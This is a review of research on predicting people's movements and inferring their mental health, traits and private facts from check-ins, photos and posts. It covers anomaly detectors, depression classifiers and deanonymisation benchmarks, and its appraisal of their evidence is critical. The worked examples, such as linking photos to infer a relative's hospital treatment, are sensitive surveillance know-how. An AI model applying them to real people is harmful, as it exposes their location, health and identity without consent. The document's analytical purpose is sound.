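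All three test sets make the task easier than it would be for someone trying to follow a person. The software receives the time of the next check-in, such as 9 p.m. on Wednesday, so it has to predict only where the person will check in, not whether they will. The researchers also removed users and places with fewer than ten check-ins, which excludes many rarely visited places. The data are from 2009 to 2013, when people used check-in apps differently.

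Recent commercial results are similar. Zhai and colleagues tested CoAST on the movements of Amap users in Beijing. The largest version's first prediction was right 30.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the company's existing system. That version was too slow for the live app, so the company deployed the smallest, which scored 28.2%, in the "Guess Where You Go" card on the home page. All these first predictions were wrong most of the time, even though a navigation company knows far more about its users than a stranger reading their check-ins.

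A longer check-in history improves predictions only up to a point. CoAST improved most over roughly the first 30 visits, and its accuracy levelled off at about 50 visits. ANCHOR was not consistently more accurate for the most active users either. In New York, it was right in 33% of cases for inactive users, 48% for normal users and 43% for very active ones. Someone who has posted a few dozen check-ins may therefore be nearly as predictable as someone with hundreds.

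### Return visits and new places

Most of IntentPOI's accuracy comes from predicting return visits. The system uses GPT-5.4 to profile the user and infer the purpose of the next trip, and a smaller model then ranks 30 candidate places, 27 from the user's history and three close to the last known location. In California and Nevada, the top-ranked place was correct 21.1% of the time. When Liu, Liang and colleagues removed the candidates taken from the user's history, this fell to 1.0%. Removing the nearby candidates instead reduced it only to 20.6%.

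That test does not directly measure accuracy on new places, since a system designed around past visits will do badly without them. But new places are hard for any system to predict. A person may have 20 regular places in a city with thousands of others, and even a correct guess that the person wants Thai food leaves many possible restaurants.

*Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, which uses detailed location traces, found that 20% to 25% of moves were to places the person had not visited before. At that rate, a system that only ranks past places could be right at most 75% to 80% of the time. Predictions are therefore likely to fail when someone does something new, such as starting a relationship, seeing a specialist or looking for another job. These may be the visits the person most wants to keep private.

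### What friends' posts add

A friend's posts can fill gaps in the record of someone who posts little. Most directly, a friend may check in at a climbing gym and tag Ben, which adds a place and a time to Ben's history even if he has posted nothing. A model can also use friends' movements when no one is tagged, because friends often live near each other, share interests or go out together.

In the best-known work on this, *Friendship and mobility* (2011), Cho, Myers and Leskovec used check-ins and phone records to estimate that routine explains 50% to 70% of people's movements and social ties 10% to 30%. Their model assumes that a person moves between two centres, such as home and work, depending on the time of day, and is more likely to visit a place if a friend has recently checked in nearby. Friends mattered more for long trips than for short ones, which makes sense because people travel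 to other cities to see friends but go to work regardless of what their friends do. The correlation does not show that one friend caused the other's visit, since both may have gone to the same concert for their own reasons, but the model can predict the visit correctly in either case.

Other methods use only friends' locations to estimate where a user is. *Localising social network users and profiling their movement*, by Pellet, Shiaeles and Stavrou, reviews several of them. A 2011 system by Davis and colleagues chose the most common location among a user's friends and was right about 40% of the time. Later researchers gave more weight to closer friends, judging closeness by measures such as how often two people mentioned each other. Most of these systems estimate a home city or region, which is much easier than predicting the specific place a person will go next.

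Data from people who are merely similar to a user can also improve predictions. IntentPOI finds users with similar habits and territory and checks where they go at the relevant time of day. Without this information, its hit rate at 1 in California and Nevada fell from 21.1% to 19.1% overall, and from 20.6% to 17.6% for users with little history. Liu, Liang and colleagues conclude that other people's behaviour matters more when a user's own record is thin. This is plausible, but most of the scores for users with little history are multiples of 1/102, so that group probably contained only about 100 cases, and its drop would amount to three predictions.

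A person's own past movements, if recorded, are still a better basis for prediction than other people's. In Nishida and colleagues' tests on New York data, GPT-4o was 35.2% accurate when given 30 random sequences from the user's own past, and at most 30.9% accurate when given the 30 most similar sequences from the whole pool of users. The user's own sequences also gave higher accuracy in the other two datasets. Data from friends and similar users is therefore most useful for predicting the movements of people who have left almost no record.

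### Predicting movement from ordinary posts

Predicting people's movements from ordinary posts is harder than from check-in apps, which most people do not use. Pellet and colleagues tried it with Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. Their software collected location tags, searched the text for place names, and used friends' locations when a user's own posts gave none. It then estimated future visits from how often a person had been to each place and the usual time between visits. The researchers report that the predicted location was right 77.72% of the time, according to participants' own answers.

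This figure is higher than any of the check-in results, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper does not report how many participants supplied answers, how close a prediction had to be, or how well a simple guess would have done. If a prediction only had to name the right city, a system that always answered with the person's home city might score as well. The participants were friends of the research team and friends of those friends, so many may have lived in the same area.

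The data also seem too sparse to infer detailed routines. The researchers collected 5,447 locations for more than 6,500 users, an average of less than one per user. Two thirds of the locations came from place names in the text of posts, and a person who writes about Paris may only be watching a film that takes place there. Only 19 locations came from coordinates or Foursquare check-ins.

Pellet and colleagues did not use photos, because the platforms had removed the location metadata. Current models could estimate some of the missing locations from the pictures, but a Markov chain is estimated from pairs of consecutive places. If software can locate one in five outdoor photos to within a kilometre, and success on one photo is independent of success on the next, it would locate both photos in only one of every 25 consecutive pairs. A kilometre is also too coarse to identify a café or gym.

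Photos with location tags avoid that problem, since they supply a place and a time as check-ins do. But people are probably more likely to photograph a holiday or a wedding than a commute. A history made from such photos would therefore include many places a person went once and few of the places they go every week, which software predicts best.

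## Flagging behaviour that departs from a person's routine

A behavioural anomaly is behaviour that departs from a person's own past routine or from that of similar people. Models that predict where a person will go next can also detect anomalies, by flagging visits they gave a low probability. Researchers have tested such detectors mostly on simulated people and on anomalies they inserted themselves. Attempts to infer depression or anxiety from photos and movements have done well in small samples, but the largest test found accuracy only slightly better than chance. When the target is rare, even a very accurate detector will be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

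### Unusual compared with what

A nurse who drives to work at midnight is unusual compared with most people but not compared with her own past. A detector trained mainly on the whole population may flag her every night, a weakness that *BeSTAD* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes to earlier systems. A detector trained on her own history will ignore her night drives but flag her if she moves to the day shift, even though most people work those hours.

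Comparing someone with similar people is useful when that person has little history, such as a student in the first week at a new university. The result depends on who counts as similar, since a midnight commute would be unusual for a teacher but not for a nurse. If the software has no record of a person's job, the right group has to be inferred, often from the same movements that are being checked.

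Some anomalies show up only when several people's movements are considered together. *CoBAD* (Wen, Cao and Akoglu, 2025) gives the example of a child who is at home at night while the parents are elsewhere. Each of them may be in a familiar place, but the combination is unusual. The method looks for unexpected meetings and absences, such as a colleague missing a regular lunch. This kind of detector needs data on everyone involved, and it can flag one person because of what another did.

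### Scoring a day of visits

The detector first learns the person's routine. Ana's table of 66 moves between home, office, café and gym, from the section on next-place prediction, is an example. The detector then gives each new move a surprise score of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the table gives that move. A move with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit.

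A move that Ana has never made would have a probability of zero, so its surprise would be infinite. To avoid this, designers set aside a little probability for new behaviour. In the table below, each row of Ana's history includes one extra imaginary move that stands for anything new.

| Day | Move | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Home to office | 12/23 | 0.94 |
| | Office to gym | 10/21 | 1.07 |
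| | Gym to home | 14/15 | 0.10 |
| | **Total** | | **2.11** |
| Wednesday | Home to gym | 4/23 | 2.52 |
| | Gym to café | 1/15 | 3.91 |
| | Café to home | 2/11 | 2.46 |
| | **Total** | | **8.89** |

Adding the surprises is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so according to the model Wednesday's sequence is about 110 times less likely than Tuesday's. Ana went only to familiar places and perhaps just had the day off, but the score would be the same if the reason were more serious.

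There are other ways to combine the visits' scores. A total grows with the number of visits, so a busy but ordinary day can score higher than a quiet but unusual one. An average avoids this but can hide one odd visit among ten normal ones. Using the highest score catches the odd visit, but one wrong location reading can then trigger a flag.

The last step is to set a threshold, for example at the score that only 1% of past days exceeded. This will flag three or four days a year for each person even if nothing in their life changes. Each person also needs their own threshold. The average surprise of someone's moves is the entropy of their routine, so people with irregular lives score high on normal days, and a shared threshold would flag them most often.

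### Three detectors and their tests

BeSTAD compares a person's movements in two periods. It describes each stop by its timing and by what a public map database shows within 500 m, 1 km and 2 km. It sorts trips into six types and builds a profile of how often each person makes each type and in what order. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of six differences between the earlier and later profiles. Changes in the mix of trips have the largest weight, followed by types the person had not made before.

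Xie and colleagues tested BeSTAD on 6,000 simulated residents of Los Angeles, using a dataset whose designers had inserted the anomalies. BeSTAD's AUROC was 0.775, compared with 0.586 for an earlier method. AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But BeSTAD's average precision was only 0.0096. This measure depends on how near the top of the ranked list the true anomalies are. It is calculated by finding the share of true anomalies in the list down to each true anomaly, then averaging those shares. The researchers had also tuned the six weights on the same dataset, which probably inflated both scores.

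BeSTAD's average precision suggests that it does not consistently put the most unusual behaviour at the top of the list, where investigators would look first, although the BeSTAD paper argues from the AUROC that it does. The earlier method's average precision of 0.002 implies that about 2 in 1,000 of the simulated people, or 12 in the sample, were anomalous. If even one of those 12 had been among the top eight names, BeSTAD's average precision would have been above 0.01.

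Xie and colleagues also point out that BeSTAD flags any large change of routine, whether or not the dataset labels it as an anomaly. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be real changes, but an investigator would still have to check them.

Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi (2026), in *IBAD*, score whole days and ignore coordinates. Their software learns a few typical days, such as a nine-to-five workday, a school day and a day at home, and describes each real day as a mixture of them. It predicts the mixture for a given date from the person's earlier days, and then measures how far the actual mixture θ is from the predicted mixture q:

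score = Σ θₖ log₂(θₖ / qₖ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from expecting q when θ is what happens. Suppose the software expects a day that is 70% work, 25% leisure and 5% home. If the day turns out that way, the score is 0. If the shares of work and home are swapped, it is about 2.5 bits.

Azarijoo and colleagues had no real anomalies to test on, so they replaced one day in each person's record with another of that person's own days or with someone else's. They tested 200,000 simulated people and 70 real people tracked by GPS, mainly in Beijing, between 2007 and 2012. The AUROC for detecting the swaps was 0.79 to 0.89 for the simulated people but only 0.60 to 0.71 for the real ones. The lower figure in each range is for swaps within one person's record, such as a weekday for a weekend day.

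The test also favoured IBAD, because the researchers kept only replacement days whose mixture of typical days differed enough from the original. Even so, Isolation Forest, a general-purpose method from 2008, did about as well on the simulated people. BeSTAD had an AUROC close to 0.50 on them, but BeSTAD looks for lasting shifts, and this test changed only one day per person.

CoBAD hides one event at a time and predicts its time, its place and who else should be there. It then scores how far the event is from the prediction, how unlikely the least expected companion was to be there, and how likely the most expected absentee was to be there. It puts the three scores on a common scale and uses the highest. Wen and colleagues tested it on two simulated datasets of 20,000 people in Tokyo, with 0.07% and 0.1% of the events altered. Its average precision of about 0.02 is roughly 20 times that of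 random guessing, but still very low. The AUROC fell from 0.76 for detecting anomalous events to 0.58 for detecting the people who had them.

| Detector | People in the test | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeSTAD | 6,000 simulated | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| IBAD | 200,000 simulated | 0.79–0.89 | 0.06–0.15 |
| IBAD | 70 real | 0.60–0.71 | 0.07–0.12 |
| CoBAD (events) | 20,000 simulated, twice | 0.76 | 0.02 |

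(Average precision depends on how common the anomalies are, so it can't be used to rank the detectors.)

Every anomaly in the table is artificial, and only 70 of the people are real. Even their activities are partly guesswork, because an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each stop as work, shopping or something else based on maps and timing. Wen and colleagues explain that no large set of real movements includes both group behaviour and labelled anomalies, and that labelling one would take too much time and expertise. Azarijoo and colleagues also take one of their illustrations, a schoolteacher who visits an industrial zone on a workday, from the television series *Breaking Bad*.

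None of these tests used social media posts either. All three detectors need a nearly complete record of stops, with start and end times, which check-ins do not provide.

### Depression and Instagram photos

Other researchers use posts to estimate a person's state of mind. In the best-known study, Reece and Danforth (2017) collected 43,950 Instagram photos from 166 people, 71 of whom had a history of depression. They measured each photo's hue, saturation and brightness, counted the faces, and recorded filters, likes, comments and the number of posts per day. A classifier then labelled each person's posts from each day as coming from a depressed or a healthy participant.

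Depressed participants' photos tended to be bluer, greyer and darker. They attracted more comments but fewer likes, and more often showed a face, though with fewer faces per photo. These participants used filters less, and when they did, they disproportionately chose one that turns pictures black and white. People who rated the photos found the depressed participants' pictures sadder on average, but their ratings were almost unrelated to how blue, dark or grey a picture was.

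Reece and Danforth say their model did considerably better than general practitioners' unaided diagnoses, which another team had pooled from 118 studies. The claim rests largely on precision, which depends on how common depression is among the people tested. Depressed participants supplied about 54% of the user-days in the main test, whereas 21.9% of the doctors' patients were depressed. The last column of the table shows the model's precision recalculated for the doctors' rate. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the classifier or doctor correctly identifies as healthy.

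| | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | Precision as reported (%) | Precision if 21.9% are depressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 51 | 81 | 42 | 42 |
| Instagram model, all photos | 70 | 48 | 60 | 27 |
| Instagram model, photos from before diagnosis | 32 | 83 | 54 | 35 |

At the same rate of depression, both versions of the model are less precise than the doctors. This comparison is rough because the doctors assessed patients, while the model classified individual days. But the main model wrongly labels more than half of healthy users' days as depressed, so it would be a poor screening tool.

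The choice of participants probably made the task easier too. The healthy group had no history of depression, and according to the erratum to the article (2017), the researchers excluded people who scored 21 or lower on a depression questionnaire. This rule can only have applied to the depressed group, so the study compared people at the two ends of the scale. Of those who began the survey, 43% refused to share their Instagram data, and they may differ from those who agreed.

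Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019) studied 4,132 Twitter users in *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*. Users with higher depression scores tended to appear alone in their profile pictures, which showed less positive emotion but not more negative emotion. The scores came from the users' language rather than a survey or diagnosis, so the study has the same weakness as the Twitter research on personality.

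### Depression and anxiety from GPS

In *Predicting Social Anxiety From Global Positioning System Traces of College Students*, Boukhechba, Chow and colleagues (2018) tracked 228 students at a US university for two weeks. More anxious students divided their time less evenly between types of place and spent more of the evening at home. At weekends, students above the clinical cut-off for social anxiety spent about 16 minutes a day at other people's homes, while the rest spent 65. A neural network using 220 movement measures correctly classified 85% of students as above or below the cut-off.

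The network also predicted scores on the 80-point anxiety scale, with a typical error of 7.1 points. Giving every student the average score would produce an error of about 9.1 points, the standard deviation of the scores, and the researchers' two comparison methods had larger errors still. The paper reports a correlation of −0.64 (−0.67 in the abstract) between anxiety and how evenly students divided their time on weekdays. If that is right, a straight line fitted to this one measure would have an error of about 7.0 points, so the other 219 measures seem to have added nothing. The researchers also tested 152 kinds of move between places and listed seven that correlated with anxiety. Chance alone would produce seven or eight at the usual 5% threshold, and they did not correct for this.

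A much larger study gives more reason for doubt. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the same procedure on 57 students and on 5,262 people from across the US to separate those with at least mild symptoms of depression from those with none. Movement data gave an AUROC of 0.82 for the students but 0.57 for the national sample, where age, gender and other demographic details did slightly better (0.59).

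One possible explanation is that the same movements mean different things for different people. Travelling only a short distance each day may be unusual for a 22-year-old in a city but normal for a 78-year-old in the country. Müller and colleagues therefore trained separate models for groups defined by age, gender, education and similar details, but the average AUROC was only 0.52. Grouping people by how they moved did not help, nor did restricting the sample to people with more GPS data. The original 0.82 may also have been partly luck, because it came from only 57 students.

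The higher figure, 0.82, is still cited in *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a review of research on undergraduates, where it is the only result from movement data alone. The review rates the evidence in all of its studies as very low quality, partly because few of them had clinicians confirm the diagnoses.

These studies examine which people are depressed rather than whether one person's condition has changed. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, set out to review correlations across people separately from correlations within one person over time. Some results on individual change are encouraging. Boukhechba and colleagues cite a study that found significant anomalies in the phone data of patients with schizophrenia in the days before a relapse. *Digital phenotyping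 for mental health conditions*, another review, describes a study of outpatients in which reduced mobility accompanied worsening depression and greater mobility accompanied manic symptoms. However, many such studies are very small and have gaps in their GPS data.

### CCTV and a rule for "psychopathy"

In *CCTV as a Smart Sensor Network*, Oatley, Crick and Bolt (2015) proposed combining street cameras with social media. Software would infer people's moods and traits from their posts, and the cameras would help check what was really happening. One of their interests was insider threats, where someone misuses legitimate access. They assumed this misuse would differ from the person's normal behaviour, but noted that normal behaviour also changes with time, place, role and emotional state.

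In the same paper, Oatley and colleagues present what they call a novel algorithm for detecting psychopathy. It is a rule with nine conditions, all based on the Big Five. A person must have very low agreeableness, very low conscientiousness and high extraversion, and meet six conditions on components of neuroticism, including high anger and low anxiety. They based the rule on research by Miller and Lynam that linked psychopathy to the Big Five in adolescents from Pittsburgh.

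The rule identified nobody among about 7,000 Facebook users with detailed personality scores. The researchers called this a good result, but then relaxed the conditions. With neuroticism dropped and "very low" replaced by "low", the rule identified nine people, and with every condition set to "medium", it identified 66. A larger set of about 3 million records lacked the detailed scores, and a version of the rule that didn't use those scores identified 1,640 people in it.

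None of this validates the rule, because the researchers had no clinical diagnoses or criminal records to compare it with and so couldn't know whether any of the 1,640 were psychopaths. They loosened the conditions only to get more matches. They also started from personality scores in an existing dataset, but the proposal depends on inferring traits from posts, which would add the large errors described in the section on pictures.

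The researchers simulated the combination with CCTV because very few of the Facebook records had usable coordinates. Their simulated people moved around a city, and about half were classed as "psychopaths" under a much weakened rule. The real camera data came from Leicester, where the researchers mapped how many recorded crimes took place within 10, 100 and 200 m of a camera. This part of the paper mostly shows the limits of the equipment. Many cameras cover too wide an area for anyone to recognise a face, and the police had said that over 80% of the video evidence they collect falls below the required standard. Oatley and colleagues warn about the abuse of profiling and the lasting stigma of false accusations.

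### When the target is rare

Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are planning a serious crime. A detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity, or recall) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

| | True cases | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

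Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 112. This is because the base rate, the share of the population with the property being searched for, is so low that 1% of everyone else is far more people than 90% of the true cases. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only ten correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

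This hypothetical detector is also far better than the real ones. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, its AUROC is about 0.995. BeSTAD's is 0.775. Under the same assumption, a detector with BeSTAD's AUROC and a 1% false-positive rate would find about 10 of the 100 cases and still raise 9,999 false flags.

A second detector can help only if its errors are independent of the first one's. If such a detector, equally accurate, checked the 10,089 flagged people, it would leave 81 true cases and about 100 false alarms. But a second detector that used the same posts would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging people who were on holiday.

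In a clinic where 100 out of 1,000 patients will relapse, the same imaginary detector would correctly flag 90 patients and wrongly flag 9. Monitoring patients who have agreed to it and are known to be at risk is therefore a much more promising use than searching the general public.

### Innocent causes and human review

Most departures from routine have ordinary explanations. On holiday, nearly every place is new, so the surprise score may be high every day for two weeks. Someone with flu stays at home and visits fewer places, which GPS studies also associate with depression. In *Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes for Unobtrusively Capturing Everyday Cognition*, Hackett, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that older adults' movements also varied with the season, their income and whether they worked.

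Irregular behaviour may even be a good sign. Hackett and colleagues expected the 37 people they tracked to do worse on measures of thinking and mood if their movements varied more from day to day. Instead, people with more varied and less routine movements tended to do better. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a steady routine is healthy.

On social media, an apparent change in routine may also just mean that the person is posting less. IBAD, for instance, assumes that people are at home unless the record shows otherwise. If it worked from check-ins, someone who lost interest in the app would appear to have stopped going out. Changes in posting are also a poor guide to mood. *Social Behavior and Mental Health* (2021), a survey of this research, cites one study that linked sudden increases in Facebook posts to symptoms of depression and another that found no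 link between depression and the number of tweets. In Reece and Danforth's data, depressed participants posted more often, but the link was no longer reliable when the researchers used only photos from before the diagnosis.

Supporters of these systems reply that a flag only helps people decide which cases to examine first. Xie and colleagues defend BeSTAD this way, and the argument has some merit. In the example above, a flagged person is about 90 times more likely than a random one to be a true case, and reviewers have about 10,000 files to read instead of a million.

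At half an hour per file, review would take about 5,000 hours, and reviewers would look into the private lives of 9,999 people who had done nothing wrong. If they correctly judged 95% of the true cases and 95% of the false ones, they would still confirm about 86 true cases and 500 false ones. To do much better, they would need information that the detector didn't have, such as a travel booking or a conversation with the person. A reviewer who sees only the same posts has little basis for overruling the software, and may read them with suspicion because the software flagged them. Oatley and colleagues list this tendency to favour evidence that fits an initial idea as a common error among analysts, along with ignoring base rates.

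## Combining many posts into a profile of one person

Posts that reveal little on their own can reveal much more together, because software can link them through repeated faces, places, dates and visible text. In a June 2026 test on synthetic photo albums, the best system recovered about 61% of the listed facts about each album's owner but had much more trouble identifying the other people in the pictures. Places and times are easier to match. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a phone dataset of 1.5 million, although linking those records to names takes another step.

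### How details add up

Each detail narrows the group of people a post could be about. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's finding that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. As a rough explanation, two genders and 80 years of birth dates give 58,400 combinations. If each of a postal code's 10,000 residents is equally likely to have any of them, about 84% will share theirs with nobody else there. A selfie, a birthday cake with an age on it and a photo of the local library could supply all three details.

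To join posts, software must also decide that two of them show the same person, place or event. Suppose Ana posts these imaginary pictures:

| Date | Picture | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 3 May, noon | A cake iced "Rosa 70", with nobody in view | Happy birthday, Mum |
| Sunday 3 May, afternoon | An older woman in a paper crown at a family lunch | Full house |
| Tuesdays 12 May, 26 May and 9 June | A coffee on a green tray | Here again |
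| Tuesday 23 June | The same older woman with a coffee on a green tray | Good company |
| Tuesday 7 July | A sandwich on a green tray, next to a napkin printed "Northfield Hospital" | Lunch |

The date links the cake to the lunch, so the woman in the crown is probably Rosa. Her face links the lunch to the café on 23 June. The trays link all the café pictures, and the napkin places the café in a hospital. The two-week interval suggests a course of treatment. Software could conclude that Ana's mother has been having treatment at Northfield Hospital since May. No single picture shows this, and Rosa has posted nothing herself. The conclusion could be wrong, since Rosa may volunteer there or Ana may be the patient.

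Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test from cases like this in *What Your Posts Reveal*. They created 50 synthetic users with ten posts each, based on patterns in 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote. Of the 781 private facts they planted, 63% could be inferred only by combining several posts, 29% could be inferred from one post, and 8% were stated outright. They planned these leaks themselves, so the percentages don't measure how often real users reveal private facts in each of these ways.

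Their score gives more credit for specific answers and for sensitive facts:

score = Σ gⱼsⱼ / Σ sⱼ,

where g is how specific a correct answer is, from 0 to 1, and s is the fact's sensitivity, from 1 to 5. Suppose someone's posts reveal a home address (sensitivity 5) and a favourite sport (sensitivity 1). A program that gets half credit for naming the city and misses the sport scores 2.5/6, or 0.42. One that finds only the sport scores 0.17.

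The researchers' program, Argus, forms hypotheses about the user, searches other posts or the web for evidence for each one, and reuses the hypotheses it accepts. It scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the best alternative, and the gain was largest for facts that required several posts. However, Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that leading models underestimate the risk from combined details even within one picture, so a chatbot's assurance that a post is safe to share may be unreliable.

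### Reconstructing a whole album

In *PAL-Bench*, Yan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a person's life software could reconstruct from a whole photo album. They invented 50 people with jobs, routines, friends and relatives, and used an image generator to produce one to two years of photos for each. The albums contain 36,659 photo records, about 733 per person. The software had to recover 840 facts about the owners and the name, relationship and social category of each of 653 other people, for a total of 2,799 items. Only about 13% of the photos contained key evidence, and the software received no questions to guide its search.

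The systems analysed records of the images rather than the images themselves. Other software had already written captions, read any visible text and grouped the faces that seemed to belong to the same person. The systems also used times and approximate locations.

The best system, PAL-TRACE, comes from the same team. It first matches names to faces, then keeps those matches fixed while it looks for facts about the owner.

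| System | Facts about the owner | Recurring people | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-TRACE with GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| PAL-TRACE with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Language model given a condensed album | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| The same approach with six extra summaries | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

(Yan and colleagues chose the GPT-5.4 version as their main result in advance.)

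PAL-TRACE's score of 0.48 is the harmonic mean of the share of people it found and the share of those it matched to the right face. On average, it found 48% of the people and matched 56% of those correctly, so it found and correctly matched only about a quarter of everyone. In the hard cases, a person's name and face appear at different events, sometimes months apart.

The 61% is a recall figure, and the researchers did not measure how many of the system's other claims about the owner were false. Even when a claim was correct, the photos cited for it often supported it only weakly, with an average score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

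Without the face data, PAL-TRACE still recovered 62% of the facts about the owner but could not identify anyone else. Without the visible text and other written clues, it recovered 34% and again could not identify anyone else. Hiding faces would therefore have protected the owner's friends and relatives much more than the owner.

### Private albums and public posts

PAL-Bench is most relevant to companies that can read an entire album, such as a cloud storage provider or the maker of an app with access to a phone's photos. Private albums hold receipts, screenshots, documents and family scenes that people never post, so its results are much weaker evidence about what a stranger could learn from a public account.

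Yan and colleagues' audit of ten real albums shows that the difference may be large. Each volunteer examined 200 of their own photos and listed 12 facts about themselves, which they did not reveal to the researchers. Of the 120 facts, 101 required more than two photos and 94 depended on sensitive evidence. The median volunteer considered only 21% of the photos suitable to share publicly.

The median fact required four photos. If each had a 21% chance of being public, independently of the others, all four would be public 0.2% of the time. This estimate probably understates the risk, because people often post related photos together and different photos may reveal the same fact. Posts also come with tags and captions that a private album may lack.

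The synthetic albums were also unusually easy to read, with visible text in 82% of photos, compared with a median of 17% in the real albums. When Yan and colleagues shortened the captions and removed some of the text, locations and faces, PAL-TRACE's scores fell only to 0.58 for facts and 0.40 for people. But they removed the text from only a quarter of the photos that had it, so about 62% of the photos in the album still had text.

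### Occupation, income and other attributes

In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had published, and asked several VLMs to infer seven facts about the person who made each one. Sixty human judges, mostly in their twenties, did the same task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the percentage of videos left unanswered in brackets.

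| Attribute (number of options) | Human judges | Qwen-VL-Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 67 | 79 (26) | 78 (43) |
| Age band (6) | 56 | 50 (19) | 73 (34) |
| Education (5) | 38 | 36 (29) | 51 (65) |
| Marital status (4) | 48 | 67 (63) | 36 (90) |
| Income band (6) | 23 | 18 (26) | 58 (71) |
| Place of residence (free text) | 31 (33) | 37 (26) | 31 (65) |
| Occupation (22) | 30 | 35 (24) | 68 (57) |

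(Qwen received whole videos and Gemini received 15 frames from each.)

The models skipped many videos while the judges almost always answered, which weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that the models' ability is superhuman. Gemini was right about occupation in 68% of the videos it answered for, but it answered for only 43% of them. It therefore named the right occupation for about 29% of all the videos, compared with 30% for the judges. GPT-4o-mini had the highest occupation score in the study, 77%, but it answered for only 3.5% of the videos, or about 18.

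Qwen-VL-Plus allows a fairer comparison because it answered more than 90% of the time for most attributes. It was three to five points more accurate than the judges on education, income and occupation, but far less accurate on age and place of residence.

The judges were also a weak standard for comparison. They got marital status right 48% of the time, while always choosing "single" would have been right about 52% of the time. They chose marketing or sales as the occupation 16% of the time, when the true share was 2%. They also seem to have seen only about 100 of the 508 videos, since they made 600 judgements at six per video.

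Gender was among the easiest attributes to infer here and income among the hardest, as in Tömekçe and colleagues' study of Reddit images. Qwen-VL-Max's 18% accuracy for income is about what random guessing among six bands would achieve, but its 35% for occupation is well above the 5% expected from guessing among 22 options.

Noticing that a picture reveals an attribute is also easier than getting the attribute right. The three small VLMs that Hrynenko and colleagues tested agreed most about whether a picture revealed someone's age group, gender or hair colour, or showed spectators or a partly visible face. But when all three reported an attribute that the human annotator had not, they were right 22% of the time for hair colour and 70% for spectators.

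More pictures of the same person should help. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the HolmesEye system on 251 volunteers, with ten photos and 12 attributes for each, including occupation, income, health and daily routine. The system compares photos in groups of three before combining the results. The researchers report that it was 15% more accurate than people on abstract attributes such as personality type and leadership, and took 3.5 minutes per volunteer, while people took 11.5. But they had asked the volunteers to choose photos that subtly reflected these attributes, and some volunteers supplied similar public images instead of their own, so someone's ten most recent posts would probably be less informative.

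### Unreliable explanations

An investigator might try to check a profile by asking the model for its reasons. Zhang and colleagues asked which objects had contributed to each answer, then hid those objects and repeated the test. For place of residence, the model rated the contribution of mobile phones at 92.9%, but hiding them raised its accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. Televisions did help the model infer income, and hiding them lowered its accuracy by 5 points. The correlation between stated and measured importance ranged from 0.71 for gender to 0.17 for place of residence.

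The models' stated confidence was also sometimes a poor indicator of accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-72B tended to be less accurate about occupation when it was more confident (r = −0.35).

Some of the reasoning relied on stereotypes. From one video, a model inferred that the person filming was a woman because of the slow, low camera movements, and that she was single because no companion or relative appeared. A viewer who shared those assumptions might find the reasoning persuasive.

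### Linking pictures to one identity

In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 VLMs on recognising private information and connecting it to a person. The researchers created 40 synthetic people, each with ten images and a written description. The test covers 36 kinds of private information, such as faces, ID numbers, health and travel. Five of its nine tasks require linking information, such as deciding whether two pictures concern the same person or following a chain from a face to a place to an identity.

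On the linking tasks, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and a version one eighth its size both scored 0.87 out of 1. GPT-5 scored only 0.46, largely because it refused 45% of the tasks. When it answered, it was right 91% of the time.

These scores are much higher than PAL-Bench's scores for identifying people, but MultiPriv's task is easier. Its models had a few relevant pictures with deliberate links between them, whereas PAL-Bench's systems had to find the links among hundreds of mostly irrelevant photos. Real accounts are more like PAL-Bench's collections, though with fewer photos and less visible text.

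### Four places and times

A few check-ins can single someone out, even without pictures. The best-known evidence is *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), which used 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave locations by the hour, to the nearest phone antenna. The researchers took random points from a person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same places at the same hours. For 95% of people, four points matched no one else's record.

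Four points can single out most people because each point rules out nearly everyone else. Suppose one person in 1,000 is near a given antenna in a given hour. If people moved independently, only one in a trillion would match all four points. Real movements overlap, since neighbours take the same trains, but not enough to hide most people. Uniqueness also falls slowly as the data become less precise. The researchers found that it falls roughly as the 1/10 power of resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

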